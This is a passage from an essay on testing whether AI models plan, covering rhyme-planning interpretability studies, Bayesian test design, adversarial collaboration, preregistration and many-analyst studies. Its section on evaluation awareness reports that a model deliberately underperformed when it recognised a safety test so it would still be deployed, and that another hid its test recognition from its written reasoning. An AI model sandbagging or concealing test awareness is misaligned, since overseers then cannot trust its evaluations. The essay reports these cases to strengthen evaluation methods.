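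The two groups define backward planning in nearly the same way, so the contradiction comes from how they tested for it. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model complete the second line with no sign that it should rhyme. Every model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance. Hanna and Ameisen had the model finish both the new line and the original one while still pushing it towards the new rhyme, and it succeeded equally often with either. That push could hide a small benefit from the wording, but even a small benefit is enough to beat chance in Maar and colleagues' test. Both sets of results would make sense if these models do plan backward, but only weakly.

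A sceptic might also question what the intervention changes. If it alters the model's record of the word it has to rhyme with, a model that improvises would end on a different rhyme too. Ma and Rui (2026) give some support to this in *Where's the Plan?*. They trained simple classifiers to read the coming rhyme from the model's state at the line break, and these worked better in larger models. They then replaced that state with one from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this produced the other rhyme in 63% of lines at the most effective layer, though the 95% confidence interval is wide (48% to 78%) because they used only five pairs of prompts. The replacement had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, even though the classifiers could read the coming rhyme from their states. Those models kept relying on the last word of the first line.

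*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) is a good example of how to divide a claim. It splits Anthropic's rhyme result into three claims: the intervention works at a single position, that position is the line break, and features for the planned word are active there before the line begins. In four small open models, with at most 2.6 billion parameters, only the first claim held up. The position was usually the last one in the prompt, right before the rhyme, where an improvising model would also choose its word.

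Anthropic and Jacopin found their features with different methods, and Jacopin's could have missed a plan stored in some other form. A further test avoids that problem by replacing the model's entire internal state at the line break. The rhyme moved in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when Jacopin changed nothing. Jacopin calls this a boundary condition rather than a refutation, which seems right because the models are much smaller than Claude.

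### How far internal evidence can go

As with test scores, finding planning is stronger evidence than failing to find it. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they describe their published cases as existence proofs. The method also relies on an imperfect copy of the model, which doesn't explain why the model attends to some parts of the earlier text over others.

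Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved away from this kind of work. For years its main aim was to understand models completely by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team now concentrates on research that could help with safety immediately or within about 6 to 18 months. Smith and colleagues describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) how Google DeepMind's team had already given up ambitious reverse-engineering for more practical problems. The change of priorities doesn't undermine the rhyme results, but a lab probably can't wait for a full account of how its newest model plans.

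The need for internal evidence is growing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so an outsider who reads its written reasoning may see less of any plan.

One newer tool translates a model's internal state into ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe the state in words and another to reconstruct the state from the description. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't explicitly reward faithful explanations, so the team checked its findings by other methods. If such a tool produced the description "planning to end on rabbit", somebody would still have to change the state and see whether the word "rabbit" disappeared from the model's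 output.

### Carrying out long projects

The practical reading is the one most people at a lab care about, and the hardest to test cleanly. The Riemann proof was a very long project, but a mathematician worked on it with Claude, and the finished proof doesn't show which of them did the planning. Models had trouble designing experiments in the Epoch exercise. This looks like a failure of planning, but it could also have been due to weak memory, technical skill or judgement, all of which a long project requires.

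A good comparison changes one of those demands and holds the rest steady. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Do large language models have a planning theory of mind?* with MindGames, a game in which a player has to persuade somebody to change their behaviour. In the main version, the player has to find out what the other person believes and wants. The baseline version requires a similar amount of planning, but the player already knows the person's preferences. People scored 11% higher than OpenAI's o1-preview in the main version (p = 0.006, meaning that a gap this large would be very unlikely if the two were equally good), but o1-preview scored higher than people in the baseline version.

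Proponents can point out that the model was better than people at the pure planning part. A sceptic can reply that finding out what you don't know is part of planning, and a planner who never thinks to ask will fail in any real organisation. In a shorter conference paper of the same name, Moore, Overmark and colleagues (2025) suggest that models may do well on other tests of understanding people by using simpler predictive abilities. The result may not hold for current models, since o1-preview dates from 2024, but the design would work just as well with a newer model.

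### Which results conflict

Most of these findings are compatible. The argument about fixed computation per token may be correct even though Gemini can solve hard planning tasks, because Gemini writes out its reasoning first, sometimes using its full allowance of 65,536 tokens. A model can therefore plan well in its written reasoning while hardly planning at all within a single step. A model that prepares a rhyme a few words ahead may also be very bad at running a project. The rhyme studies differ mainly on how common planning is and where in the text it happens, both of which seem to vary between models.

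The contradictions largely disappear when each reading of "does it plan?" becomes a claim with a number in it. The thresholds below are arbitrary, and two opponents would start by negotiating their own.

| Reading | A claim that could fail | How it fares |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | The model solves at least 60% of new tasks, and random names cost it less than a tenth of those | True of Gemini 3.1 Pro (68%, losing 6%), false of GPT-5 (57%, losing 26%) |
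| Mechanistic | Replacing the state at the line break changes the rhyme in at least half of lines | Probably true of Gemma-3-27B (63%), false of Qwen3-32B |
| Practical | The model finishes a month-long project to a client's satisfaction half the time, with nobody else revising the plan | The Epoch tasks, though different, point towards no |

### What makes a test worth running

A claim can be precise and still make a poor test, because the result has to be more likely if one side is right than if the other is. The Bayes factor measures this. It is the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Bayes' theorem then says how far the result should move somebody:

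posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 0.8/0.2, or 4.

Suppose two researchers disagree about whether a model plans, with the proponent putting the probability at 0.8 and the sceptic at 0.2. They devise a test and agree that a model that plans would pass it with probability 0.7, and one that doesn't with probability 0.2. The Bayes factor for a pass is 0.7/0.2, or 3.5. If the model passes, the proponent's odds go from 4 to 14, a probability of about 0.93. The sceptic's go from 0.25 to 0.875, a probability of about 0.47. After three passes on independent tests of the same strength, the sceptic would be at about 0.91.

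Suppose the sceptic thinks that a model that doesn't plan would also pass with probability 0.7, perhaps because the problems resemble its training data. The Bayes factor for this sceptic is then 1, so neither a pass nor a fail should change their view of whether the model plans.

| Researcher | Before | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proponent | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Sceptic who accepts the proponent's figures | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
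| Sceptic who expects a pass at 0.7 either way | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With the unmoved sceptic, a pass leaves the two researchers further apart than before, although both have reasoned correctly. Asking each side what it expects to happen isn't enough either. The proponent should forecast a pass with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6, while the unmoved sceptic forecasts 0.7. So the sceptic can be more confident of a pass than the proponent, and can truthfully say afterwards that the result was no surprise. Each side therefore has to give two probabilities of a pass before the test, one under each hypothesis. If either side's two numbers are the same, they need a different test.

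In the rhyme research, for example, finding that an intervention works at only one position is little evidence of a plan. When Jacopin injected random features in place of the rhyme feature, those also had their strongest effect at the final position in 10 of 10 trials on Gemma, 9 of 10 on Llama and 6 of 10 on Qwen, though the effects were much smaller. A single effective position is therefore about as likely without a plan as with one, so its Bayes factor is close to 1. The Claude result was informative because the effective position came several words before the rhyme.

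Opponents may be able to measure some of these probabilities instead of guessing them. They could run the test on a classical planner, which certainly plans, and on a program that only looks up the most similar solved problem. A test that both programs pass equally often isn't worth giving to the model.

### Adding up many small tests

Few tests are decisive, and opponents who insist on a decisive one may never run any. Corcoran, Hohwy and Friston (2023), in *Accelerating Scientific Progress Through Bayesian Adversarial Collaboration*, propose a more general approach that can use informative but inconclusive studies. Each side expresses its theory as a statistical model that assigns a probability to every possible result. After each study, the two sides compare how much probability their models gave to the actual result, and the evidence accumulates on a common scale.

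Bayes factors from independent studies multiply, so ten weak tests with a factor of 1.5 each give a combined factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. By the same arithmetic as in the example above, that would take the sceptic from 0.2 to 0.94. This works only if the tests are independent. Ten versions of Blocksworld would probably share the same flaws, so multiplying their factors would count the same evidence several times.

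This scoring also penalises vagueness, because a side whose theory could explain any result has to spread its probability across all of them. Suppose a test has ten possible score bands and one side says pattern matching could produce any of them, so it gives each a probability of 0.1. If the other side gave 0.5 to the band where the score lands, it gains a factor of 5.

A group of consciousness researchers called Intrepid plans to analyse its experiments this way. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* describes one, which tests integrated information theory's prediction that differences in the brain's connections should distort a person's sense of space even where there is no neural activity. The experiment will provide more evidence about that theory than about its rivals, and other experiments in the project have different targets. A dispute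 about planning could use the same arrangement, with one test that is risky for the proponent and another for the sceptic. The opponents would still have to supply the probabilities for the calculation, and for a loose idea such as "pattern matching", agreeing on them may take most of their time.

### When the dispute is only about the word

Sometimes the two sides simply mean different things by "planning." To find out, they can stop using the word, list every test that either side can think of, and each write down the probability of each possible result. If their probabilities match on every test but they still disagree about whether the model plans, their dispute is about the meaning of the word.

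Gemini's Blocksworld recipe could produce such a dispute. Two people might agree that the model will succeed with 400 blocks by putting everything on the table first, and that it will usually fail if asked for the shortest solution, but disagree about whether to call the recipe a plan or a habit. No further experiment on Blocksworld would settle that disagreement, so they could just report the two predictions they share.

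The two sides should still be slow to conclude that they disagree only about the word "plan". People who agree about every test on the list may disagree about one that isn't on it. For example, someone who calls the recipe a plan may well expect more from the same model on a month-long project than someone who doesn't. Each side could name the test most likely to surprise the other. If neither can, they can stop arguing about the word, unless something depends on it, such as a company rule for models that "plan".

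In that case they need to argue about the definition, and McQueen and Müller's procedure can end that argument. The procedure succeeds if the critic concedes that an objection can be met, but only with a new and non-obvious argument, or if the advocate concedes that the theory needs revising. For instance, someone who counts the Blocksworld recipe as planning might revise their definition to require that the model compare at least two courses of action before choosing one.

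## The adversarial collaboration protocol, step by step

Two opponents can test a claim with numbers in it, but they still have to agree on the details, run the test and accept the result. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, offer eight suggestions for doing this, based partly on their own experience. Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman disagreed about a famous finding in psychology, and Barbara Mellers served as their arbiter. An arbiter is a neutral person trusted by both sides who holds the data, records predictions and rules on disagreements.

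### The dispute over Linda

In the early 1980s Kahneman and Amos Tversky told people about Linda, a bright, outspoken 31-year-old woman who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. Most people judged it more probable that Linda was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction effect. Kahneman and Tversky thought people were judging probability by resemblance, and Linda sounds more like a feminist bank teller than a typical bank teller.

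Later researchers found that the mistake went away when they asked for frequencies, such as how many of 200 women like Linda are bank tellers. Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that it came back if separate groups judged the two categories, so that nobody saw both and noticed that one contains the other. Hertwig then objected that "bank tellers and active feminists" might mean everyone who is one or the other, like "friends and colleagues" in "We invited friends and colleagues to the party." On that reading, it isn't a mistake to give a higher estimate for "bank tellers and active feminists" than for "bank tellers."

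Hertwig had some evidence for this from students in Munich, who estimated how many of 1,000 women like Linda fit certain descriptions. The average estimate was 132 for bank tellers and 337 for "bank tellers and active feminists", but 125 for "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement". Three in ten students who judged the "and" phrase asked the experimenter which meaning to use.

Kahneman agreed that "and" can be ambiguous but doubted that people in the 1996 study had misread it. They needed a phrase on which their predictions differed. "Who are" wouldn't work, because both expected it to remove the effect. Hertwig suggested "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", which is clumsy but hard to misread. He predicted that it would also remove the effect, while Kahneman predicted that the effect would survive. Kahneman also proposed "feminist bank tellers", which has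 no "and", and expected an effect there as well.

### Three experiments and two explanations

Mellers collected the data. Each participant judged one of the disputed phrases or categories, and in two of the experiments they also judged unrelated "filler" categories, such as high school teachers. The table gives the average estimates for 100 people like Linda. An asterisk marks a phrase whose estimate was significantly higher than the one for bank tellers.

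| Category or phrase | Experiment 1: one filler | Experiment 2: no fillers | Experiment 3: five fillers, ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminists | 58.1 | 47.7 | 47.9 |
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Joined by "and" | 39.9* | 30.4* | 26.4* |
| Joined by "and are" | 40.2* | 21.8 | 22.8* |
| Bank tellers who are feminists | 34.6* | 23.1 | – |
| Feminist bank tellers | 32.3* | – | – |
| Feminists who are bank tellers | 27.6 | – | – |

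The first experiment contradicted Hertwig's prediction, because "and are" produced the same effect as "and". "Who are" also produced an effect, which neither of them had expected. But a second story, about a bohemian dropout named James who might be an artist or a Republican, produced no effect with any phrase. They suspected that the filler categories were the cause, because participants had given James's filler, the unemployed, a higher average estimate than artists, and this seemed to shrink the difference between artists and Republicans.

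Hertwig therefore asked for a second experiment without fillers. This time the effect disappeared with "and are" (21.8 against 21.4 for bank tellers) but remained with "and", as Hertwig had predicted for the first experiment. Kahneman then asked for a third, with five fillers and an instruction to rank all the categories before estimating. The effect with "and are" came back. Each had got a favourable result from the experiment he had asked for. This fits a point Kahneman makes in a later lecture, *Adversarial Collaboration*, that theorists pick designs their intuition tells them will support their view, usually without realising it.

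They still disagreed afterwards. Kahneman considered the ambiguity explanation "conclusively rejected", because the unambiguous phrase had worked just like the ambiguous one in two of the three experiments. He thought that people who see a phrase alone think about its wording, while people who also see fillers start comparing and rely on resemblance. Hertwig pointed out that between the second and third experiments the estimate for bank tellers fell from 21.4 to 14.3, while the estimate for "and are" hardly changed, so the choice of fillers could create the effect by lowering the estimate for bank tellers. He also thought that ambiguity still explained the second experiment well.

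Hertwig's observation is a good one, but neither explanation is secure, because the experiments differed in more than their fillers. The first used Ohio State students who filled in a long questionnaire at home for course credit. The second paid Ohio State students a dollar each, and the third used volunteers in a class at Berkeley, with only about 40 in each group. Any of these differences might have shifted the averages. Kahneman also mentioned a much more direct test of the original question, having people mark on a Venn diagram what they took "and" to mean, but none of the three experiments included it.

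Mellers and colleagues nonetheless counted the project a success. They judged it by whether it had produced surprising results, useful discussion and new hypotheses to test. Nobody had foreseen that the wordings "and" and "and are" would produce the same results with fillers and different results without them. Hertwig also conceded that ambiguity was only one cause of the effect, and Kahneman conceded that people don't always judge by resemblance. Those criteria are generous, and meeting them wouldn't be enough for a lab that has to decide within days whether to release a model.

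### The eight suggestions

The suggestions adapt an earlier protocol of Kahneman's to what the three had learned. In order, with the problem that each one addresses, they are:

1. Propose joint research instead of writing a critique, and bring in an arbiter if the two sides' theories or methods are far apart. Kahneman complains that critics usually attack the weakest argument in a caricature of the other side's position, and that hardly anyone concedes anything in a reply.
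2. Agree on a first study that could change minds. Each side says beforehand how it would interpret a result it doesn't expect, and the arbiter writes this down. Otherwise people misremember what they predicted or reinterpret it.
3. If the sides disagree about unpublished data, repeat that study as part of the first one, so that they aren't arguing from different facts. Hertwig's Munich study was unpublished. The first joint experiment included its "who are" phrase and found an effect where Munich had found none.
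4. Accept in advance that the first study won't settle the matter, and let each side propose one more. The losing side nearly always sees a flaw once the result is in. This gives it a fair chance to test that flaw, and a limit on the number of rounds stops the project from going on forever.
5. Agree at the start to publish one article with everyone as an author. The arbiter can write the introduction, the results and the agreed conclusions, and each side gets a separate discussion of fixed length if they still disagree. This prevents two rival accounts of the same experiment.
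6. Give the arbiter control of the data, with the right to publish alongside only one side if the other stops cooperating. The article must then report what happened. Without this rule, a side that disliked the result could bury it.
7. Do everything quickly and to agreed deadlines, because delay breeds discord.
8. Give the arbiter the casting vote on where to publish, and warn the editor that major revisions may be impossible. A reviewer who wants a paragraph rewritten could reopen a compromise that took weeks to reach.

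In an earlier disagreement with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, Kahneman had seen how easily people explain away an unwelcome result. He would design an experiment and get her to agree that a certain result would contradict her theory. When he got that result, as he expected, she would find a plausible reason within minutes why it didn't contradict her theory. He did the same when she designed a test of his view.

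People find it much easier to reconcile their theory with an unexpected result once they've seen it, which Kahneman calls the "15 IQ point benefit". Before the result, they have to reason forward from the theory, and it's hard to think of the extra assumption that would make an unexpected outcome fit. Afterwards, they can work backwards from the outcome. A written prediction doesn't prevent this, and Kahneman expects people to go back on their commitments in good faith. But it lets everyone else see that the explanation came after the result.

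The suggestions don't include a rule for how much a result should change either side's mind. The two probabilities described earlier, of a pass if the model has the ability and of a pass if it doesn't, would provide one. Hertwig and Kahneman made opposite predictions about "and are", but without probabilities, those predictions can't show how much either of them should have changed their mind.

### Earlier and later versions

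*It Was Science at Its Best*, from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, describes an earlier published adversarial collaboration, a 1988 project in which Gary Latham and Miriam Erez disagreed about whether people perform better when they help set their own goals. Edwin Locke mediated. Before designing anything, the three went through both sides' old experiments and listed every difference that might explain the conflicting results.

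They found five main differences, some of which nobody had considered. For example, Latham's instructions were friendly and described the goal as difficult but attainable, whereas Erez's only gave people a score to reach. The published articles had left such details out. Latham and Erez planned two experiments, with two more if needed, and ran all four. They concluded that a goal that is assigned and explained works about as well as one that people help to set. The article disclosed the experimenters' mistakes, and all three wrote separate closing comments.

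A comparison like theirs would be an easy first step in a dispute about AI, where the important difference may be one line of a prompt. Opponents could compare their prompts, token limits and scoring programs, and might find that they don't need a new experiment.

*Generative Adversarial Collaborations* (Blohm, Isik and colleagues, 2024) describes another version, which starts at the Cognitive Computational Neuroscience conference (CCN). Teams with opposing views answer an open call, publish their proposal for comment and hold a three- to four-hour workshop. They then have about six months to write a joint paper on how to resolve their disagreement. The experience of 15 teams suggests that part of a controversy often comes from the two sides using words such as "generalization" and "representation" differently. Some teams found that their controversy largely disappeared once they had cleared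 up these differences in usage.

CCN counts 20 of these collaborations from 2020 to 2025, and its *Generative Adversarial Collaborations* (2026) lists three more that began in August 2026. One asks whether NeuroAI, which brings AI models into the study of the brain, has the right methods. The format is good for finding out what people disagree about, but it mainly produces plans that nobody has to carry out. Blohm and colleagues report that some teams stalled after the workshop, when busy senior members had little reason to continue. They suggest putting an early-career researcher in charge of keeping the work moving.

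McQueen and Müller's five-step template is for disputes that no experiment can easily settle. The two sides first agree on the theory's weak points. The critic then builds the strongest version of the theory and practises defending it before raising objections. The advocate checks the objections for misunderstandings and has to answer them using only what the theory already contains. If the advocate can answer them all easily, the two sides have nothing to publish yet. McQueen and Müller tried this on each other's theories, swapping roles between projects.

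*Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences* (2026) proposes using AI agents to design the experiments. Each agent represents a rival theory and suggests experiments where the theories' predictions differ. The system chooses the experiment expected to be most informative. So far the participants have been simulated from a known theory, so that the researchers could check whether the system identified the right one. Human opponents could use such a system to look for a good test, though they would still have to agree to be bound by that test.

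### Adapting the steps to an AI model

All eight suggestions carry over to a dispute about what an AI model can do. The version below is only a proposal.

| Suggestion | What it could mean for an AI model |
|---|---|
| Joint research | The sides exchange prompts, scaffolds and sample logs before either writes a critique |
| Agreed first study | They freeze the model version, prompts, budgets and scoring, and the arbiter records both sides' forecasts |
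| Repeat disputed data | They rerun the disputed result with its original settings, on the original model if they still can |
| Further rounds | Each side may change one thing, such as the scaffold, and try again on new tasks |
| Joint authorship | They write one report, with a short separate discussion from each side |
| Arbiter holds the data | The arbiter keeps the unseen tasks and complete logs of every run, including crashes and retries |
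| Deadlines | They finish before the lab has to decide anything or retires the model |
| Casting vote on venue | The arbiter decides where the report goes if the sides can't agree |

Elicitation needs its own rule, because a sceptic who writes the prompts has little reason to make them good. The two sides could get the same working hours, computing budget and practice tasks. Each would hand a finished set-up to the arbiter, who would run it on tasks neither side had seen. A sceptic could also spend part of the budget looking for leaked answers and ways to cheat the grader, which would probably be more useful than building a scaffold half-heartedly.

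If the claim is that the model *can* do something, it seems fair to judge the claim by the better set-up, but the arbiter shouldn't take the higher of the two final scores, because luck would inflate it. If both set-ups had a true success rate of 50%, the higher of two independent scores on 50 tasks would average about 54%. The arbiter could avoid this by using the practice tasks to choose the better set-up and then counting only its score on the unseen ones.

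The unseen tasks need protection too. The arbiter could write them after both sides have submitted their set-ups, or keep them somewhere neither side can access. Nobody should test them in an ordinary chatbot account, where they could leak.

### What to write down before the first run

Preregistration means recording the hypotheses, methods and analysis in a dated document before seeing the results. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, offers a template for research that treats models as experimental subjects, and most of it applies to capability tests. Researchers using it have to record the exact model version instead of a family name like "GPT-4", and the full text of every prompt instead of a summary. They also record the randomness settings, the limits on tokens, time and retries, the scoring rule, and how they will handle refusals and malformed answers.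 If another model grades the answers, they have to specify that model and its prompt as well.

Vaccaro also wants researchers to disclose their trial runs. Trying 15 prompts before registering one can be legitimate, but the researcher may have kept the prompt that gave the answer they hoped for. In an adversarial collaboration, the arbiter could keep the logs from the practice period.

To show how much these choices matter, Vaccaro tested models for anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to pull people's estimates towards it. The experiment had 2,430 versions, combining nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. On an index where people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6, the results ranged from below zero, meaning estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could have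 reported a robust human-like bias by picking three models that agreed, or no bias by picking others.

Some of that spread may be real, because the nine models may not all have the same bias. But freezing one model would still leave 270 versions, and if opponents can choose among them after the fact, each will probably find one they like.

Preregistration gives the two sides a fixed plan for when to stop testing. Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, see little benefit in it when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost is the problem, because it lets people keep trying until something works. Adversarial collaboration weakens this reply a little, since the sceptic can rerun the proponent's test and expose a lucky prompt. But the proponent can then rerun the sceptic's test, and at a dollar a run they could go on like this for months without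 a fixed plan.

Vaccaro allows the plan to include decisions that depend on early results, provided the researchers write the rule first. For example, they could agree to switch to harder tasks from a reserve set if accuracy in the pilot is above 90%. That would help opponents who can't tell in advance how hard the tasks should be. If they can't agree on a single prompt, they can register several and a rule for combining the scores, such as taking the average or the worst case.

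Logs are important even when the model version is fixed, because a company may change a model's behavior without changing its name. If a later rerun gives a different answer, the arbiter can use the logs to check whether the model has changed or somebody made a mistake the first time.

### Testing a model that nobody has used yet

Preregistration works best when the data don't exist yet. That is hard to guarantee with a model that is already available, because someone could run the experiment privately and register the plan after seeing the results. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest that researchers develop their method on current models, register it, and then run it on the first eligible model released afterwards. They can't have tuned the method to that model because they had no access to it.

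Thomas and colleagues tested this on two questions where they knew there was nothing to find. In one, models had to say whether a person or an AI wrote each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, before large language models were widely available to the public. In the other, models compared food diaries from pairs of consecutive days and said which day had fewer calories. The second day had fewer about half the time. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings, some of them slanted, on 20 models from four companies. They counted a combination as a successful "hack" if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI or chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

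On the next model, 17 of 23 hacks failed for the reviews (73.9%) and 32 of 44 failed for the diaries (72.7%). The researchers also followed their own advice by registering their plan on March 25, 2026, six days before xAI's Grok 4.20 came out. Six of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model failed on Grok 4.20.

The diary result is less impressive than it looks, because with only 100 pairs a fair coin would reach the 53% threshold about 31% of the time. In the published results, 44 of the 184 valid diary scores (24%) reached it. After a hack had worked on one model, the same combination reached the threshold on the next model 27% of the time, only slightly more often. Many of these hacks were therefore probably luck, and testing on fresh diaries might have exposed them as well as testing on a fresh model did. In the reviews, by contrast, only 12% of all scores reached the threshold,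 but 26% did after a hack had worked on the previous model, so some prompts do seem to carry their slant from one model to the next.

The method depends on clear rules about which model to test next. Thomas and colleagues recommend making the rules clear enough for an outsider to tell whether any new release qualifies, and deciding in the plan when to discard a model. They would have discarded one if more than half of its answers were invalid. For someone who registered on a random day during their study, the median wait for the next model was about ten days, though the wait would usually be longer for a test restricted to one company's models.

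Their method is for researchers who use models as measuring tools, and it needs some changes to settle a dispute about ability. Testing the next model can't show whether the current one is safe to release, because they are different models. It could settle a broader claim, such as that reasoning models can't solve a certain kind of puzzle without writing out the steps. Both sides would need to forecast how the next model will do. It may well be better than the current one, so a sceptic who based a forecast on the current model could be right about that model and still lose.

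A lab also has unreleased models, which could shorten the wait, but some of the people in the dispute may already have used an early version. The arbiter should therefore choose a version that neither side has used.

### What is easier and harder with models than with people

Experiments are much easier to repeat on a model than on people. Each round of the Linda project needed new students, because anyone who had already answered the question might be influenced by having seen it. A model with its memory turned off sees the question as new every time, and a short test can be rerun in hours. Hertwig and Kahneman could have given the same frozen model every phrase with no fillers, one filler and five, in random order, hundreds of times each. They wouldn't have had to wonder whether Berkeley students differ from Ohio State students. But a task that takes an agent days is still slow and expensive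 to repeat.

Time is a bigger problem for AI labs than it was in psychology. Kahneman and Treisman took eight more years to publish their experiments, and a later collaboration between Kahneman and Gary Klein on expert intuition took six or seven. OpenAI released six of the ordinary chat models on Thomas and colleagues' list between August 2025 and April 2026. Even the six months that CCN allows for a position paper could be too long. A lab that wants a useful answer would have to set deadlines of a few weeks and keep the tested version of the model running until the arbiter has finished with it.

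The most serious new difficulty is that a model may recognise that it is being tested. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports that reasoning models sometimes behave differently when they detect an evaluation. They may focus on passing it, or comply more readily with a harmful request because nothing real seems to be at stake. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes a more worrying case. When the safety group Apollo Research tested Meta's model Muse Spark, the model named Apollo and METR in its written reasoning and deliberately underperformed so that Meta would still deploy it.

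Complete logs won't always reveal this. According to the same post, researchers had to look inside Anthropic's model Mythos to discover that it was recognising tests and adjusting its behaviour, because its written reasoning didn't show this. The tendency also seems hard to train away. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn describes a short training run in which awareness of being tested increased even though researchers had removed every example that showed it.

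If a model holds back when it recognises a test, its failures are even weaker evidence of inability than usual, and if it tries harder, its successes may overstate how well it would do in ordinary work. The arbiter could reduce the problem by taking tasks from the lab's real work and mixing them in with everyday requests. A lab can also change the model's test awareness directly. The Hawthorne study found patterns of internal activity that go with test awareness, and used them to make open-weight models more or less aware. If a model's score stays the same when the lab reduces that awareness, recognition probably isn't affecting the result much.

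The losing side can also blame its loss on the model recognizing the test, which is hard to disprove afterward. Opponents should therefore agree beforehand on what would show that recognition had spoiled the test, such as a gap of more than ten percentage points between scores on tasks that look like a test and scores on matched tasks that don't.

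## What happens when many teams analyse the same data

Opponents can freeze the model, the prompts and the scoring rule, but someone still has to draw a conclusion from the logs. Researchers in several other fields have used many-analysts studies to measure how much the conclusion depends on who analyses the data. The organisers give every team the same data, so sampling chance can't explain why their answers differ. They also let each team choose its own approach, and *Consensus-based guidance for conducting and reporting multi-analyst studies* describes this as a way to find out whether a result depends on the analysis.

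### Red cards, brain scans and immigration

In *Many analysts, one dataset*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The teams answered with odds ratios, where 1 means that skin tone makes no difference and 2 means that the darkest-skinned players have twice the odds of a red card. The estimates ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams (69%) found a statistically significant effect in the expected direction, and nine (31%) found no significant effect. Someone who had hired just one of these teams would have had nearly a one in three chance of hearing that there was no clear evidence of an effect.

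In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same brain scans of 108 people who had accepted or refused a series of gambles. All but one team had published this kind of research before. Each team tested nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions. For one hypothesis, 84.3% of teams reported a significant result. For three others only 5.7% did, and for the remaining five the share was between 21.4% and 37.1%. On average, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority, and the maximum possible is 50%. At least four teams reported a significant result for every hypothesis, so someone who wanted a positive answer for any of the nine could have found a method that a real research group had used in good faith.

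In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) asked 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care, using surveys from 31 countries. The teams had little reason to want a particular answer, because everyone who finished became a co-author whatever they found. They submitted their analysis plans before running them, and the organisers checked their code.

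The 71 teams that produced numerical results ran 1,253 statistical models. A little over half of the estimates weren't significantly different from zero. About a quarter were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, and 16.9% were significantly positive. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, which made 89 conclusions in total. Teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these (60.7%), supported it in 23 (25.8%) and judged it untestable with the data in 12 (13.5%). (The paper prints 28.5% for the 23, apparently by swapping two digits.) The teams disagreed a little less than these figures suggest, because "reject" generally meant that a team had found no effect or nothing conclusive.

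This result also shows a limit of preregistration, because each of the 73 teams could have preregistered a different plan. If two opponents agree on one plan, they won't see that another pair might have chosen a different plan and got a different answer.

Each of these projects used a single dataset, which could have been unusually awkward. Balázs Aczél and Barnabás Szászi led a much broader project, which randomly sampled 100 published studies from the social and behavioural sciences and had at least five analysts redo the analysis behind one claim from each study. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that 74% of the reanalyses reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. The estimates matched less often than the conclusions. Only 34% came within 0.05 of the original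 on Cohen's d, a scale that measures effects in standard deviations, and 57% came within 0.2.

In about a third of the 100 studies, every analyst reached the original paper's conclusion, according to the Max Planck Society's *Felix Rusche contributed as an analyst to a large-scale international replication study* (2026). If each reanalysis had the same 74% chance of agreeing, all five would agree only 22% of the time (0.74⁵). The disagreement therefore seems concentrated in certain studies, while other findings hold up under almost any reasonable analysis. An outsider who reads only the original paper can't easily tell which kind of finding it contains.

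### The non-standard error

In the largest of these single-dataset projects, described in *Nonstandard Errors* (Menkveld, 2024), 164 teams tested the same six hypotheses about financial markets. A non-standard error is the spread in estimates that comes from analysts' choices rather than from sampling. Menkveld (2022) measures it with the interquartile range, the width of the band that holds the middle half of the teams' estimates.

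Suppose nine teams receive the logs of a model's attempts at 150 tasks, and each estimates the model's success rate. The teams make different choices, such as whether to count a run that crashed. From lowest to highest, their estimates are 50%, 53%, 56%, 58%, 60%, 62%, 64%, 67% and 70%. The non-standard error is the gap between the estimates a quarter and three quarters of the way up the list. These are the third and the seventh, so it is 64 − 56, or 8 percentage points. It would still be 8 if the highest estimate had been 95%, because extreme estimates don't affect it.

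The ordinary standard error of a 60% success rate on 150 tasks is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 150) = 0.04,

or 4 percentage points. It describes how much the estimate would typically vary if the testers drew another 150 tasks of the same kind. The non-standard error describes how much it would vary if they kept the same logs and changed the analyst.

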